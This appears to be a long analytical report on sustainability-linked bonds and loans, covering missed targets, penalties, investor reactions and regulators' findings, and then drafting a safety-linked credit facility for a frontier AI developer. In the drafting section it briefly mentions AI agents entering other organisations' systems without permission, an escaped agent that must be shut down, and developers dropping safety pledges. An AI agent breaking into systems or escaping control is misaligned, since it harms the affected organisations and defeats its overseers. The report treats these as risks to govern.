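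Accor, Air France-KLM and Ampol announced missed targets within about a week of each other in early 2026. Air France-KLM cited supply chain problems, faulty engines on its Airbus A220 aircraft and longer routes around conflict zones, according to Business Travel News Europe. Half of its €1 billion of bonds matured on May 31, 2026, five months after the test year ended, so a coupon step-up would have cost it almost nothing on that half. Instead, it had to pay €750 per bond at repayment. If each bond has a face value of €100,000, that is €3.75 million, the same as two years of the 37.5 bp step-up on the other half. A redemption premium can therefore penalize a missed target even when the bond matures soon after the test.

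According to GuruFocus, the French hotel group Accor attributed its miss mainly to growth in countries such as China and India, where electricity is more carbon-intensive. Emissions per square metre of hotel fell by around 15% between 2019 and 2024, so Accor might have met a 15% reduction target adjusted for its size. Ampol, an Australian fuel company, blamed its miss on interruptions at its Lytton refinery. It will repay the bond at 101% of face value in 2028.

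Several other issuers have missed targets. Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025) names Legrand, a French maker of electrical equipment, and Europcar, the car rental company. Europcar had to pay a step-up, according to GlobalCapital's *Rigour is route for SLB market to survive huge wave* (2025).

The penalties in the table whose totals are known or can be calculated add up to roughly €110 million. Enel owes about three-quarters of that.

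### How often issuers miss

TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* says these bonds struggled to attract buyers partly because investors found it hard to imagine ever receiving a step-up. But until recently, issuers had few chances to miss a target. By early 2025, 400 issuers had sold 823 sustainability-linked bonds, according to ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* (2025), and most had not yet reached their first test.

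| Year of test | Bonds tested | What is known about the results |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15, counting only bonds that qualify for the main indices | Enel missed on ten bonds, though not all may be among the 15 |
| 2024 | About 24 | Four of 17 bonds missed |
| 2025 | About 250 | No complete count appears to be public |

The 2023 figure comes from Barclays research that S&P Global cites, and the other two come from the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute (AFII). Penalties equaled about a quarter of the number of bonds tested in 2024 and probably more than half in 2023. Dividing by all 823 bonds sold instead makes misses look very rare.

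Neither rate is reliable. The 2023 tests depended largely on one company, whose ten bonds were all tied to the same figure and so amount to a single result. In 2024, four of 17 bonds missed their targets (24%), but with so few bonds the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to almost 50%. That range includes all the estimates, from 14% to 39%, that Feldhütter and colleagues derived from issuers' past performance, so it is not yet possible to tell which of their assumptions was right.

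Outsiders forecast the 2024 results fairly well. AFII reviewed 24 bonds and judged that 14 had met their targets or were likely to, four had an even chance, and three were unlikely to succeed, according to Sustainable Investor's *Over Half of SLBs Likely to Hit Targets*. If half of the even-chance bonds are counted as misses, the total is five out of 21, also 24%. A lender that follows published data closely may therefore be able to predict a miss, as AFII did with Enel and A2A.

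A portfolio manager at the investment firm PIMCO told Sustainable Investor that the majority of bonds with tests in 2025 were on track. Many could still have missed their targets. If 55% of 250 bonds met their targets, more than 110 did not, and even the 2024 rate would produce about 60 misses. Far fewer companies have publicly reported misses, although verification takes months and many small issuers get no press coverage.

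According to ABN AMRO, the Climate Bonds Initiative found in 2024 that KPIs were more often off track than on track. That does not mean that most issuers went on to miss their targets. The bank mentions Enel as a company whose KPIs were all off track, but Enel's *Statement on KPI#1* reports 2025 emissions of 97 grams per kilowatt-hour, well below that year's target of 130.

Counts of missed targets are also probably too low. ABN AMRO found that few issuers publish regular reports, and that these reports are often unclear about whether the company is on track. San Miguel Industrias, which sold a $380 million bond in Peru, had published so little recent information that AFII could only give it an even chance of meeting its target, according to GlobalCapital. Some companies may also have avoided a miss by changing their baseline, as Enel could have done, and nobody appears to count those cases.

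### What is known about loans

The loan market, at roughly $1.6 trillion, is more than five times larger than the bond market, but far fewer of its misses are public. The first known miss on a loan was again by Enel, according to Bloomberg's *Enel Faces Higher Rate on €13.5 Billion Loan After Emission Miss* (2024). Enel's largest revolving credit facility used the same emissions target as its ten bonds.

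| | Ten bonds | Revolving credit facility |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About €10 billion | €13.5 billion |
| Headline step-up | 25 bp | 5 bp |
| Cost a year if fully drawn | About €25m | €6.75m |
| Cost a year if undrawn | Does not apply | €2.4m |

Enel had drawn only €41 million from its revolving credit lines at the end of 2023, so the figure for undrawn credit is the relevant one. Missing the target therefore added less than 2 bp a year to the cost of the loan, compared with 25 bp on the bonds. The banks had committed more money than the bondholders but would receive a tenth as much in extra interest and fees.

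The margin on Accor's credit line moves even less, rising or falling by 0.83 bp depending on the results, and Accor has not drawn on the line. A fully drawn €1 billion facility with the same adjustment would cost the company an extra €83,000 a year after a missed target.

Many loans offer only a discount, so a missed target triggers no penalty that outsiders could notice. Some lenders can declassify a loan after a miss, which removes its sustainability-linked label. The LMA's model clauses, revised in 2026, now list a prolonged breach and repeated failure to deliver a compliance certificate among the events that let lenders do this, according to Mondaq's *LMA Updates Draft Provisions For Sustainability-linked Loans*. A public announcement that a loan has lost its label may be the only sign outsiders get of a missed target.

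We therefore cannot say whether borrowers miss loan targets more or less often than bond targets. A safety-linked credit line for an AI developer would leave the same gap unless the contract required the developer to publish its results.

### How investors reacted

Bondholders have generally not sold after a miss. Funds with an ESG label held 60% of Public Power Corporation's bond, yet the rating agency Fitch saw no significant selling or change in price, according to Euromoney. A Fitch analyst told S&P Global that investors would have been more likely to sell if the company's own performance, rather than the energy crisis, had caused the miss.

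Enel's bonds rose in price, which lowered their spreads, the extra yield investors demand over a reference rate. TwentyFour Asset Management reported that spreads on Enel's sustainability-linked bonds fell by 5 to 10 basis points on the day. MNI's *Enel (Baa1/BBB): SLB Step Event* (2024), published the next morning, reported a fall of 10 to 20 basis points for the affected bonds.

When Enel confirmed the step-up, the spread should have fallen by about 25 bp if investors had ignored the possibility, and not at all if they had been certain of it. The actual fall of 5 to 20 bp suggests that the price already reflected between a fifth and four-fifths of the penalty. Investors had plenty of warning, since Enel's emissions were still 173 grams per kilowatt-hour after the first half of 2023, according to Energy Connects' *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event*.

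AFII's Josephine Richardson told IPE that bond prices may move once when the issuer confirms a missed target and again when Bloomberg updates the coupon in its database, because some investors notice only then. Axpo's bonds had not repriced when Net Zero Investor reported the company's misses. A2A's miss surprised investors less because its strategy updates in early 2024 had already pointed to a shortfall, which they had partly allowed for.

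Investors may have minded the missed targets despite these reactions. A bond that pays more after a miss should rise in price, which could have hidden some dissatisfaction. Enel's ordinary debt would better show how the miss affected its standing, but Euromoney notes that the company had sold no conventional senior unsecured bonds since 2019.

### What the issuers did next

Michaël Soued of Ostrum Asset Management told Sustainable Investor that future borrowing costs are the real deterrent, because a miss makes later bonds more expensive. Enel's experience gives little support to this. Enel sold $2 billion of new sustainability-linked bonds within about ten weeks of confirming its miss, according to Hogan Lovells (2024), the law firm that advised it. It sold another €750 million in February 2025 at a 3% coupon, according to its financing subsidiary, Enel Finance International. Investors may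 have charged Enel slightly more because of the miss, but they were clearly willing to lend.

Enel's next big bond sale, in September 2025, had no sustainability target. It raised $4.5 billion and drew orders for about $14.4 billion. PV Tech's *Enel issues US$4.5 billion bond, says it ‘no longer needs’ sustainability financing* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it had already made enough progress on renewable power and emissions. Another possible reason is that ordinary bonds carry no penalty for missing a target. Enel, the largest issuer of sustainability-linked bonds, left the format voluntarily, and nothing in its old contracts prevented it from doing so.

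Enel's 2025 emissions, at 97 grams, were about a third below the 148-gram target it had missed for 2023. But it keeps paying the extra 25 bp on any of the ten bonds still outstanding, so catching up brought no relief from the step-up. A safety-linked instrument could give the developer a reason to recover after a miss by ending the step-up once it met the original target in, say, two consecutive tests.

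Public Power Corporation seemed likely to miss another target in 2023, according to GlobalCapital, and later replaced its bond with a green one. A2A sold a green bond in January 2025, three months before its documents confirmed that it had missed its target. Neither choice proves that the companies were escaping their targets, since a green bond also suits a utility that plans to build wind and solar farms. Accor, Air France-KLM and Ampol missed their targets too recently for a later result to mean much.

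Issuance of sustainability-linked bonds fell from over $100 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by GuruFocus. The decline began in 2022, before most of the misses, so fear of paying a step-up cannot be the main cause.

### Whether a paid step-up is a success

Supporters of these bonds welcomed the misses. Analysts at Sustainable Fitch told investors that Enel's miss showed that its target was ambitious, and Erik Bennike of the pension fund PensionDanmark called such misses "a proof of concept", according to IPE. The payments do show that the contracts are enforceable. The companies in the table accepted the penalty, apparently without a court case, and Enel did so even though it may have had a way to avoid it.

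A borrower can miss a target that was not ambitious. Ampol exceeded its limit by 3.5% after breakdowns at one refinery, which is little evidence of how demanding the limit was. To judge ambition, a lender has to compare the target with the borrower's starting point. Axpo, for example, promised to add four times its existing capacity, and Enel needed to cut emissions by 35% in a year.

Critics see the penalties as too small to change companies' behavior. Before Enel missed its target, IEEFA described the financial consequences of a miss as "highly limited", and Soued considers current penalties insufficient for large companies with strong cash flows. Latham & Watkins makes the narrower point that a step-up may be too small to make an issuer put its target first in a crisis.

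The penalty matters relative to the cost of avoiding the miss, though, so comparing it with the issuer's size can mislead. Enel's power stations emitted 52.1 million tonnes in 2022, which at 229 grams per kilowatt-hour implies output of about 228 billion kilowatt-hours. At that output, the 12-gram shortfall comes to about 2.7 million tonnes. Meeting the target would have saved Enel €83 million in step-ups, or roughly €30 a tonne. Power companies in the EU were already paying around €80 a tonne for their emissions in 2023, so the bonds raised the price of emitting those tonnes by more than a third.

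That is a real incentive, but it did not outweigh a gas shortage in which coal was needed to maintain the electricity supply. The step-up was also all or nothing, so once Enel was sure to miss, it gave the company no reason to finish at 160 grams instead of 200. A safety-linked contract could avoid this by setting smaller penalties at several levels, so that a developer that is going to miss its target would still pay less for a narrower miss.

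Missed targets do not show how many other companies met theirs because of the penalty, since the record does not distinguish those companies from ones that would have succeeded anyway. Disclosure is the clearer benefit. Richardson told IPE that without these bonds, some issuers might not be telling investors how they were doing.

Companies can miss or drop their climate pledges when no contract requires a result. Researchers at Harvard and Berkeley followed 1,041 companies with climate targets for 2020 and found that 61% met their targets, 9% reported failing and 31% quietly dropped them, according to SLR Consulting's *Are science-based targets still working?*. Only three of the companies that failed drew media attention.

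AI developers have also revised or dropped safety pledges, and a private loan would let them miss a target just as quietly. The loan agreement should therefore require the developer to publish each result beside its target the same day it reports to its lenders.

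## Borrowers' conduct and the tightening of standards after 2022

Companies that disclose the terms of their sustainability-linked loans have tended to maintain their environmental and social performance afterwards, while the performance of companies that keep the terms private has declined. Whether the loans caused either result is much less clear.

### Whether borrowers improved

Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Lending*, examined 1,831 sustainability-linked loans that companies around the world signed between 2016 and 2021. They searched loan records, press coverage and company reports for any measurable KPI that affected the interest rate, and found none for 681 of the loans (37%).

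They then followed the ESG scores of 313 borrowers that had disclosed a KPI, 138 that had not, and about 20,000 companies that never took out such a loan. They used difference in differences, which compares the change in borrowers' scores after signing with the change at other companies over the same years. If a borrower's score rises from 70 to 71 while other companies' scores rise from 60 to 63, the estimated effect is a loss of 2 points.

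| Result | KPI disclosed | KPI not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ESG score after signing | No significant change | 2.5 to 3 points lower |
| Direct emissions relative to revenue | No significant change | Higher |
| Total cost compared with an ordinary loan | 8 to 13 bp more | 16 to 18 bp more |
| Share of credit lines drawn before signing | Similar to matched companies | 9%, against 23% at matched companies |

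The fall erased roughly 30% of the lead borrowers had held over other companies before signing. When Kim and colleagues paired each borrower with a similar company in the same country and industry, the fall was smaller, at about 1.8 points, but still significant.

They conclude that borrowers in the first group used the loan to certify good performance they already had, while those in the second used the label as a substitute for effort. The figures on credit lines support this, because a ratchet matters little on credit that a company barely uses. But a company that expects its results to get worse also has a reason to keep its targets private. The expected decline could then explain both the secrecy and the falling score, without the loan having had any effect.

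Kim and colleagues also found that disclosing borrowers were less likely to renegotiate their loans when their ESG scores had improved. They suggest that these companies were satisfied with the discounts they had earned. This also means that companies with worsening scores renegotiated more often, which is less reassuring for lenders. The data show which loans were amended, but not whether the amendments loosened a target.

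Findings on the average borrower differ. Auzepy and colleagues compared listed EU and US borrowers with similar companies that had ordinary loans, using scores from a different agency, MSCI. They found no improvement or decline in the overall score or in the environmental, social and climate scores. Kim and colleagues found a similar result for disclosing borrowers.

Dursun-de Neef, Ongena and Tsonkova found in *Green versus Sustainable Loans* that firms' environmental and governance scores rose after they took out sustainability-linked loans. Firms that took out green loans cut their emissions, but their scores for human rights, community relations and product responsibility fell. The economists claim only that a sustainability-linked loan "surely precedes" an improvement and may signal one.

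Testing the KPIs themselves would be more useful than using a broad score. The 2023 draft of *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin) came closest to doing this. It matched the KPIs in loan contracts to categories of ESG incident recorded by RepRisk, a data company. Borrowers were more likely to suffer such incidents after signing than before, relative to their peers. Incident records can still miss a real improvement, for example when a company cuts its energy use but has a serious accident.

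### Why the loans' effect is hard to isolate

Borrowers in Kim and colleagues' study already had better ESG scores than other companies before they signed their loans. Because of this selection, comparing the two groups afterwards measures their earlier differences as well as the effect of the loans.

The March 2026 version of Du and colleagues' paper, which covers 5,600 loans from 2016 to 2024, focuses on whether banks gave sustainability-linked loans to companies that were already safer. Borrowers with these loans were about 3.4 percentage points less likely to default during the loan than matched companies with ordinary loans. When the researchers adjusted for each company's credit rating three months before signing, the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Banks had lent to companies that were already safer, and the loans did not noticeably reduce their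 risk of default.

The 2023 draft reached nearly the opposite conclusion about risk. It covered 1,606 loans up to 2021 and found no sign that banks favoured safer borrowers. It also tested ESG performance, which the 2026 version does not. The later version still concludes that these loans rarely change what borrowers do, but its evidence on borrowers' conduct is limited to defaults and credit ratings. A company can halve its emissions without becoming any less likely to default, so that evidence is a poor measure of whether sustainability targets work.

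Matching companies on their past records controls only for differences that researchers can observe. Suppose two property companies each have an ESG score of 60. The first has already decided to replace its boilers, and it asks for a sustainability-linked loan because it expects to meet the target. The second has no such plan and takes out an ordinary loan. Two years later, the first scores 68 and the second still scores 60. A researcher who matched the two companies would attribute the 8-point difference to the loan, even though the new boilers would have produced it without the loan.

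The opposite error is also possible. A company may ask for the loan just after its best year, when its record looks most impressive, and then return to its usual level, and the study would attribute the decline to the loan. To separate these effects, a researcher needs companies that got the loans for reasons unrelated to their plans. For example, if one bank switched all its renewing clients to sustainability-linked terms on a fixed date, the researcher could compare their later results with those of another bank's clients.

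There are too few leading AI developers for any of these methods, but a lender could compare two measures within one developer. It could tie the loan's margin to how long the developer takes to shut down an escaped agent, and also record how long it takes to notify victims, with no money attached. If only the shutdown time improved, the loan would be a plausible cause. The developer might also have moved staff from notification to shutdown, so the lender would need to check whether notification had slowed.

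### What banks gained from selling the loans

The FCA's *Review of the Sustainability-Linked Loans (SLL) Market*, a letter the UK regulator sent to banks in June 2023, describes a conflict of interest. Banks typically counted these loans towards their own sustainable finance targets, and some paid staff partly for reaching those targets. This gave those bankers a reason to accept weak KPIs, because a loan with an easy KPI counted as much as one with a demanding KPI. One firm told the FCA that it considered only 30% of the 250 such loans completed in 2022 fit for purpose, and that half had KPIs that were not robust. This is one firm's judgement, but it had little reason to exaggerate the problems of its own market.

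The FCA also found that borrowers had little reason to care about the result. Investment-grade companies typically faced a step-up of about 2.5 bp, capped at around 5 bp, while step-ups for lower-rated companies ran to 25 or 30 bp. Neither had grown since the market began, although interest rates had risen. Anthropic is rated just below investment grade. On its $15 billion facility, fully drawn, a 2.5 bp step-up would cost only $3.75 million a year, a tenth of the cost at 25 bp. A better rating could therefore weaken a safety-linked step-up if banks followed their usual practice.

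Fees may have been worth more to banks than the ratchets were to borrowers. Kim and colleagues found that interest margins at signing were about the same as on ordinary loans, so the extra 8 to 18 bp in total cost came mostly from fees. On a $500 million loan, that is $400,000 to $900,000 a year, while a 5 bp discount for meeting every target would save the borrower $250,000. Kim and colleagues attribute the fees to the extra work of administering and monitoring the loans. Even if that is right, borrowers paid more in extra costs than they could recover by meeting their targets.

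Du and colleagues found that after banks first included an ESG measure in their executives' pay, their loans were 35 percentage points more likely to be sustainability-linked, or 17 points in a stricter comparison. This gives only limited support to the FCA's concern because the test does not adjust for the year. Sustainability-linked loans and ESG-linked pay were both spreading in the same period, so part of the increase may have happened anyway. The pay measures also covered ESG in general and did not reward executives specifically for making these loans.

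According to Kim and colleagues, an average of 60% of the lead banks on a sustainability-linked loan had led an earlier loan to the same borrower in the previous five years, compared with 51% on similar ordinary loans. A bank that knows its client may monitor it better, but it may also be reluctant to reject the client's proposed target. Banks told the FCA that the relationship could count for more than the borrower's sustainability record. Banks that lend to AI developers face a similar temptation, since several joined Anthropic's facility in the hope of winning work on its share offering.

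### How the voluntary principles changed

The LMA and its counterparts in Asia and the US published their first loan principles in 2019 and have revised them several times, most recently in March 2025. ICMA followed with bond principles in 2020. The two sets now have similar provisions, but the loan principles were initially weaker on verification.

| Clause | Loan principles | Bond principles |
|---|---|---|
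| Verification | The 2019 version let the parties decide whether to have an outside review. Since 2021 an outsider must check the results at least once a year. | An outsider must check the results at least once a year, as in the first version. |
| Ambition | Early versions asked for ambitious and meaningful targets. The 2025 version also requires targets to go beyond existing law and stay ambitious for the life of the loan. | Targets must go beyond "business as usual", as in the first version. |
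| Recalculation | The parties settle this in the contract, often using the trade bodies' model clauses. | The issuer may include terms for events such as a merger or a change in the law. |

Verification requirements tightened the most, probably because they are the easiest to write down. A bank can tell at once whether an outsider has signed a report, which is easier than judging whether a target is ambitious. The rule on recalculation is the loosest of the three, even though a borrower that controls the baseline can make a verified result meaningless.

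The principles are voluntary, so a revision changes what the market expects of new loans but does not alter the terms of existing ones. Only about half of the loans that Auzepy and colleagues scored had yearly external verification, although many of them predate the 2021 rule.

In 2023 the FCA also suggested linking KPIs more closely to borrowers' published plans for cutting emissions. This would let outsiders see whether a loan target matched what a company had already promised. The version of an AI developer's safety framework attached to the loan could serve the same purpose.

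### What the FCA found two years later

The FCA's *The sustainability-linked loans market* (2025), a second letter to banks, reports that practice had improved. Loans that once had many unrelated targets now tended to have two or three that mattered to the borrower's business. Large loans increasingly had several banks acting as sustainability coordinators, which led to harder questions about borrowers' proposals. Some banks had refused to arrange loans whose targets were too easy or irrelevant, and had then helped the same clients prepare better ones.

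Banks had also partly addressed the conflict of interest. The staff who negotiated a loan and managed the client typically no longer decided whether it counted towards the bank's sustainable finance target. A few banks did not count these loans towards their targets at all, usually because the targets covered only "climate" or "green" finance. A lender to an AI developer could similarly separate the roles by giving the decision on the safety KPI to people whose pay does not depend on closing the deal.

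The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the evidence for the original problem. The FCA relied on discussions with banks and a sample of their lending frameworks, so it mostly learned how banks described their own practices. It gave no new figure to compare with the 30% that one firm had considered fit for purpose in 2022. It also found that the margins for meeting or missing a target were still very small, and that the cost of reporting and outside assurance still kept smaller companies out of the market.

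The FCA has taken a relaxed view of missed targets. *FCA speech raising standards in transition finance* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025) reports that Alicia Kedzierski, an FCA official, said in November 2025 that a miss is a sign the product is working if the target was ambitious. Some borrowers seem to agree, since the FCA knew of companies, mostly frequent users of this kind of debt, that had missed their targets but kept the sustainability terms when they refinanced. With a step-up of 2.5 bp, however, keeping the terms costs a company very little even if it expects to miss again.

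### Why lending fell

The FCA accepts that higher standards may temporarily reduce lending by filtering out badly designed loans. Du and colleagues' figures show a much earlier fall in lending.

| Year | Sustainability-linked loans | Share of all corporate loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $193 billion | 3.1% |
| 2020 | $261 billion | 4.4% |
| 2021 | $777 billion | 9.8% |
| 2022 | $292 billion | 4.2% |
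| 2023 | $277 billion | 4.2% |
| 2024 | $337 billion | 3.8% |

The FCA's first letter cannot explain the collapse, because lending fell by 62% in 2022 and the letter came out in June 2023. In the first full year after the letter, lending rose by 22%. The annual verification requirement, which dates from 2021, fits the timing better. Verification adds a cost that could easily exceed the discount on a small loan, but it would have had to deter a great many large borrowers to cause a fall this large.

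Du and colleagues blame growing suspicion of greenwashing, citing evidence from bank deposits. At banks that made these loans in 2016 and 2017, deposits grew about 6 percentage points a year faster afterwards, relative to comparable banks. Across all the loans up to 2024, deposits grew about 2 points slower. The researchers infer that depositors first admired the loans and later distrusted them. But few depositors are likely to know which loans their bank has made. The banks that made these loans were also about three times as large as the others by market value, and large banks may have lost deposits for other reasons when interest rates rose.

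Higher interest rates also reduced borrowing, but total corporate lending fell by only 13% in 2022. If sustainability-linked loans had kept their 2021 share of that smaller market, banks would have made about $675 billion of them. The smaller market therefore accounts for about $102 billion of the $485 billion fall, or roughly a fifth. Higher rates may have reduced sustainability-linked lending further by making the discount seem trivial. A 5 bp saving is 2.5% of the interest on a loan at 2%, but less than 1% of the interest on a loan at 6%.

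Politics is a plausible cause of the decline in the US, where opposition to ESG investing grew during these years. Among the listed companies that Auzepy and colleagues studied, borrowing through sustainability-linked loans fell in 2022 by 28% in the US and 12% in the EU. US companies' share prices also dropped by about 0.5% around the announcement of a loan, while EU share prices barely moved. But borrowing in the two regions together fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in Du and colleagues' worldwide figures. An American backlash could not account for most of that difference, which must come from unlisted companies, other regions or the way each team counted.

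For 2023, the Moody's analysts' total is about twice Du and colleagues' $277 billion. On either count, stricter standards probably explain some of the decline, but no study has measured how much. The size of this effect would matter more for AI than it does for sustainability, because a market with thousands of possible borrowers can function without the ones that dislike strict terms. If a safety standard put off two or three leading AI developers, lenders would have almost nobody to apply it to.

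The timing of renewals may also have contributed to the decline in lending. Companies rushed to sign in 2021, and many of these facilities last five years, so those borrowers did not need new ones in 2022. General Mills' revolving facility, for example, dates from April 2021 and would have run until 2026. If timing explains much of the decline, lending should recover as the 2021 loans come up for renewal. Timing was not the main reason if borrowers instead renew without the sustainability terms.

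## A worked example of a safety-linked credit facility

The loans that the FCA criticised had weak KPIs, tiny ratchets and little public reporting. A safety-linked loan could easily have the same flaws, so its wording matters. The example below is an invented five-year, $5 billion revolving credit facility for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI's bank credit line is about the same size.

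Both KPIs measure the developer's conduct. One tracks how quickly it tells organisations that its agents have broken into their systems, and the other tracks whether outsiders test its models before many people use them.

### The terms, clause by clause

> 1. The lenders commit $5 billion until January 4, 2032. The developer pays 1.25% a year above the benchmark rate on whatever it draws. The safety terms bind every company in its group that trains, runs or releases models.

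The last sentence stops the developer from moving a model to a subsidiary outside the contract. According to Macfarlanes' *Sustainable drafting for sustainability linked loans*, the LMA's model clauses are written on the assumption that sustainability terms cover every facility in an agreement. The specimen extends this coverage to every company. The 1.25% margin matches the one Anthropic would pay on its own facility at the lowest investment-grade rating.

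> 2. If agents that the developer operates enter another organisation's systems without permission, the developer tells that organisation and the lenders. KPI 1 is the longest time the developer took to tell both in any case that year, counted from the first internal alert or outside report, whichever came first.

A developer that finds an incident and reports it promptly pays nothing extra, so the clause does not discourage detection as a charge based on the number of incidents would. The clause uses the longest time because an average could hide one bad case. It does not cover agents that customers operate.

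> 3. KPI 2 is the share of new models that an outside evaluator tested for at least 28 days before more than 100 employees or any customer could use them. The lenders must approve the evaluator, and Schedule 1 lists what the evaluator may examine. The share excludes smaller versions of models the evaluator has already tested.

The deadline comes before wide use by staff because the models behind the Hugging Face break-in were still internal. Without the list in Schedule 1, the developer could give the evaluator 28 days with a restricted version of the model. Developers may find this KPI easier to accept than a fixed delay before release. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company accepts embedded evaluators but refuses to slow down alone.

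> 4. The accountancy firm in clause 6 confirmed the 2026 baselines before signing. The developer's targets are:
>
> | Year | Longest notification time | Share of new models tested |
> |---|---|---|
> | 2026 (baseline) | 9 days | 1 of 4 |
> | 2027 | 5 days | At least half |
> | 2028 | 3 days | At least three-quarters |
> | 2029 to 2031 | 3 days | All |

Fixing every target at signing avoids the "sleeping" loan and the annual reset of targets that discourages good results. The lenders should still ask for the developer's own forecast. If the developer already plans to have outsiders test three of its four models in 2027, the first target for KPI 2 requires nothing new.

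> 5. For each target it misses, the developer pays 0.25% of the full $5 billion, whether or not it has drawn the money. If it misses the target for KPI 1 but takes no more than ten days, it pays 0.1%. Payment is due on April 30 for the previous calendar year, and the last payment is still due after the loan has ended. If the developer cancels the facility, it pays at once for every target that the verifiers cannot confirm it is meeting that year.

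With an ordinary ratchet, missing a target in the final year would cost the developer nothing, because there would be no later interest to raise. A lump sum due on a fixed date solves that and also prevents the kind of delay that gave A2A an extra year at the lower rate. The 0.1% rate still gives the developer a reason to hurry after the third day.

Charging for each target separately is stricter than the LMA's term sheet. Taylor Wessing's *Loan Market Association updated term sheet for sustainability linked loans* (2023) describes a form with four KPIs in which the margin can rise if the borrower meets fewer than two targets, so a borrower could miss two and avoid an increase.

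> 6. The lenders choose an accountancy firm, which checks KPI 1 against the developer's original monitoring records. The evaluator certifies its own dates and access for KPI 2. The developer pays both the firm and the evaluator, and both report to the lenders and the developer by March 31, listing anything the developer withheld. If the developer causes a delay, it pays $1 million a month, and after three months the lenders treat any unreported target as missed. If a report later proves wrong, the developer pays the difference.

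To protect its access, the evaluator certifies only what it saw and never decides whether money is due. The Chancery Lane Project's *Sustainability linked loans* has a stricter model clause for late certificates, which allows 30 days after the test date and another 15 business days to fix the failure. After that, the result is a default, a higher margin or declassification, whichever the parties chose. The specimen allows longer because AI verifiers will be doing this for the first time. The specimen's last sentence also has a precedent in the LMA's form, which includes a separate clause on inaccurate certificates, listed in Slaughter and May's *ACT Borrower's Guide to Sustainability Linked Loan Terms*.

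> 7. Schedule 1 reproduces the developer's safety framework as it stood at signing, and later versions do not alter this agreement. The developer sends the lenders each change to the framework within five business days. A target or definition in this agreement changes only if lenders holding two-thirds of the loan consent in writing and the evaluator certifies that the new one reduces risk at least as much as the old. The change applies from the next January 1.

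This clause prevents the developer from turning a miss into a pass by editing its own policy. Unlike in the Koppers agreement, a lender that does not reply counts as refusing. Chambers' *Model provisions for sustainability linked loans* explains that under the LMA's guidance, a renegotiated target should never be less ambitious than one the borrower has announced publicly. That is weak protection with an AI developer, which could lower its public target before renegotiating the loan.

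> 8. The lenders receive one-fifth of each payment. A safety research fund named in this agreement, independent of the developer and the verifiers, receives the rest and may sue for it. The lenders cannot waive the fund's share.

If the developer misses one target, the lenders receive $2.5 million and the fund receives $10 million. Ten banks with equal shares would get $250,000 each. That could pay for someone to read the reports closely, but it is too little to make a bank want the developer to miss a target.

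> 9. The developer publishes each result beside its target on the day the lenders receive it. A missed target is not a default. The lenders may withdraw the loan's safety-linked label, but the payments continue.

Publication matters because misses on private loans usually go unnoticed. The second sentence follows the LMA's current approach. Norton Rose Fulbright's *What do you need to know about the new LMA drafting* explains that a breach of the sustainability terms changes the price or removes the label but does not cause a default. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that this makes a breach much less likely to accidentally trigger cross-default clauses in the borrower's other debts.

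The third sentence departs from the LMA's approach, under which losing the label also ends the margin adjustment. Mondaq's *LMA sustainability linked loans precedent term sheet* notes that the form deliberately avoids raising the margin to its highest level on declassification, so that losing the label is not punitive. JD Supra lists a false certificate and a serious ESG controversy among the suggested grounds for declassification. If lenders copied that wording, a developer could cause a scandal, lose the label and owe nothing further for missing its targets.

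### What a missed target costs beside revenue

Each missed target costs up to $12.5 million. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion on October 31, 2026, up from $65 billion at the end of July, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic’s potential record IPO draws orders for six times the shares available*. At that rate it takes in $12.5 million about every 81 minutes, so missing both targets would cost it less than three hours of revenue a year.

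A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, and Anthropic bases its figure on the last 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that the company's actual revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion. At that rate, about $68 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $12.5 million every 97 minutes. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so it takes in the same amount in a little over two hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cautions that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

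The harder comparison is with the cost of delaying a release. Suppose a developer loses 5% of one month's revenue by releasing a model a month late. The table shows how large a one-year charge on $5 billion would have to be to match that loss, and how that figure changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost of the delay | Matching charge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate, 5% lost | $338 million | 675 bp |
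| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, 5% lost | $283 million | 565 bp |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 5% lost | $208 million | 417 bp |
| Anthropic's run rate, 5% lost but half recovered later | $169 million | 338 bp |
| Anthropic's run rate, 1% lost | $68 million | 135 bp |

No published figure shows what a month's delay costs, so the percentages are guesses. A delay would probably reduce profit by almost as much as revenue, though, because the developer would save little on computing. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic must pay for capacity under its non-cancellable contracts whether or not it uses that capacity.

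On the first row's assumptions, each day of delay costs Anthropic about $11 million, so avoiding a 25 bp charge is worth a delay of about one day. The charge could still affect KPI 2 if the evaluator can work while the developer runs its own tests, because the release might then be delayed by only a day or two.

KPI 1 is cheaper to meet. If a $5 million incident team raised the developer's chance of avoiding the full charge from 40% to 90%, it would save an expected $6.25 million, more than it would cost.

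The charge also becomes smaller relative to the business as the developer grows. A charge of about 540 bp would have matched a 5% loss at July's run rate, but three months later the matching charge was 675 bp. A drafter could instead set the charge as a share of the developer's revenue. At 0.1% of Anthropic's current run rate, it would be $81 million a year.

### If the developer never draws the money

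Because OpenAI and Anthropic may never draw on their bank lines, clause 5 charges for the whole commitment.

| How the contract applies 25 bp | Fully drawn | Undrawn |
|---|---|---|
| To drawn money only | $12.5 million | Nothing |
| To drawn money, with a smaller rise in the undrawn fee, in the same proportion as Enel's | $12.5 million | About $4.4 million |
| To the whole commitment, as in the specimen | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |

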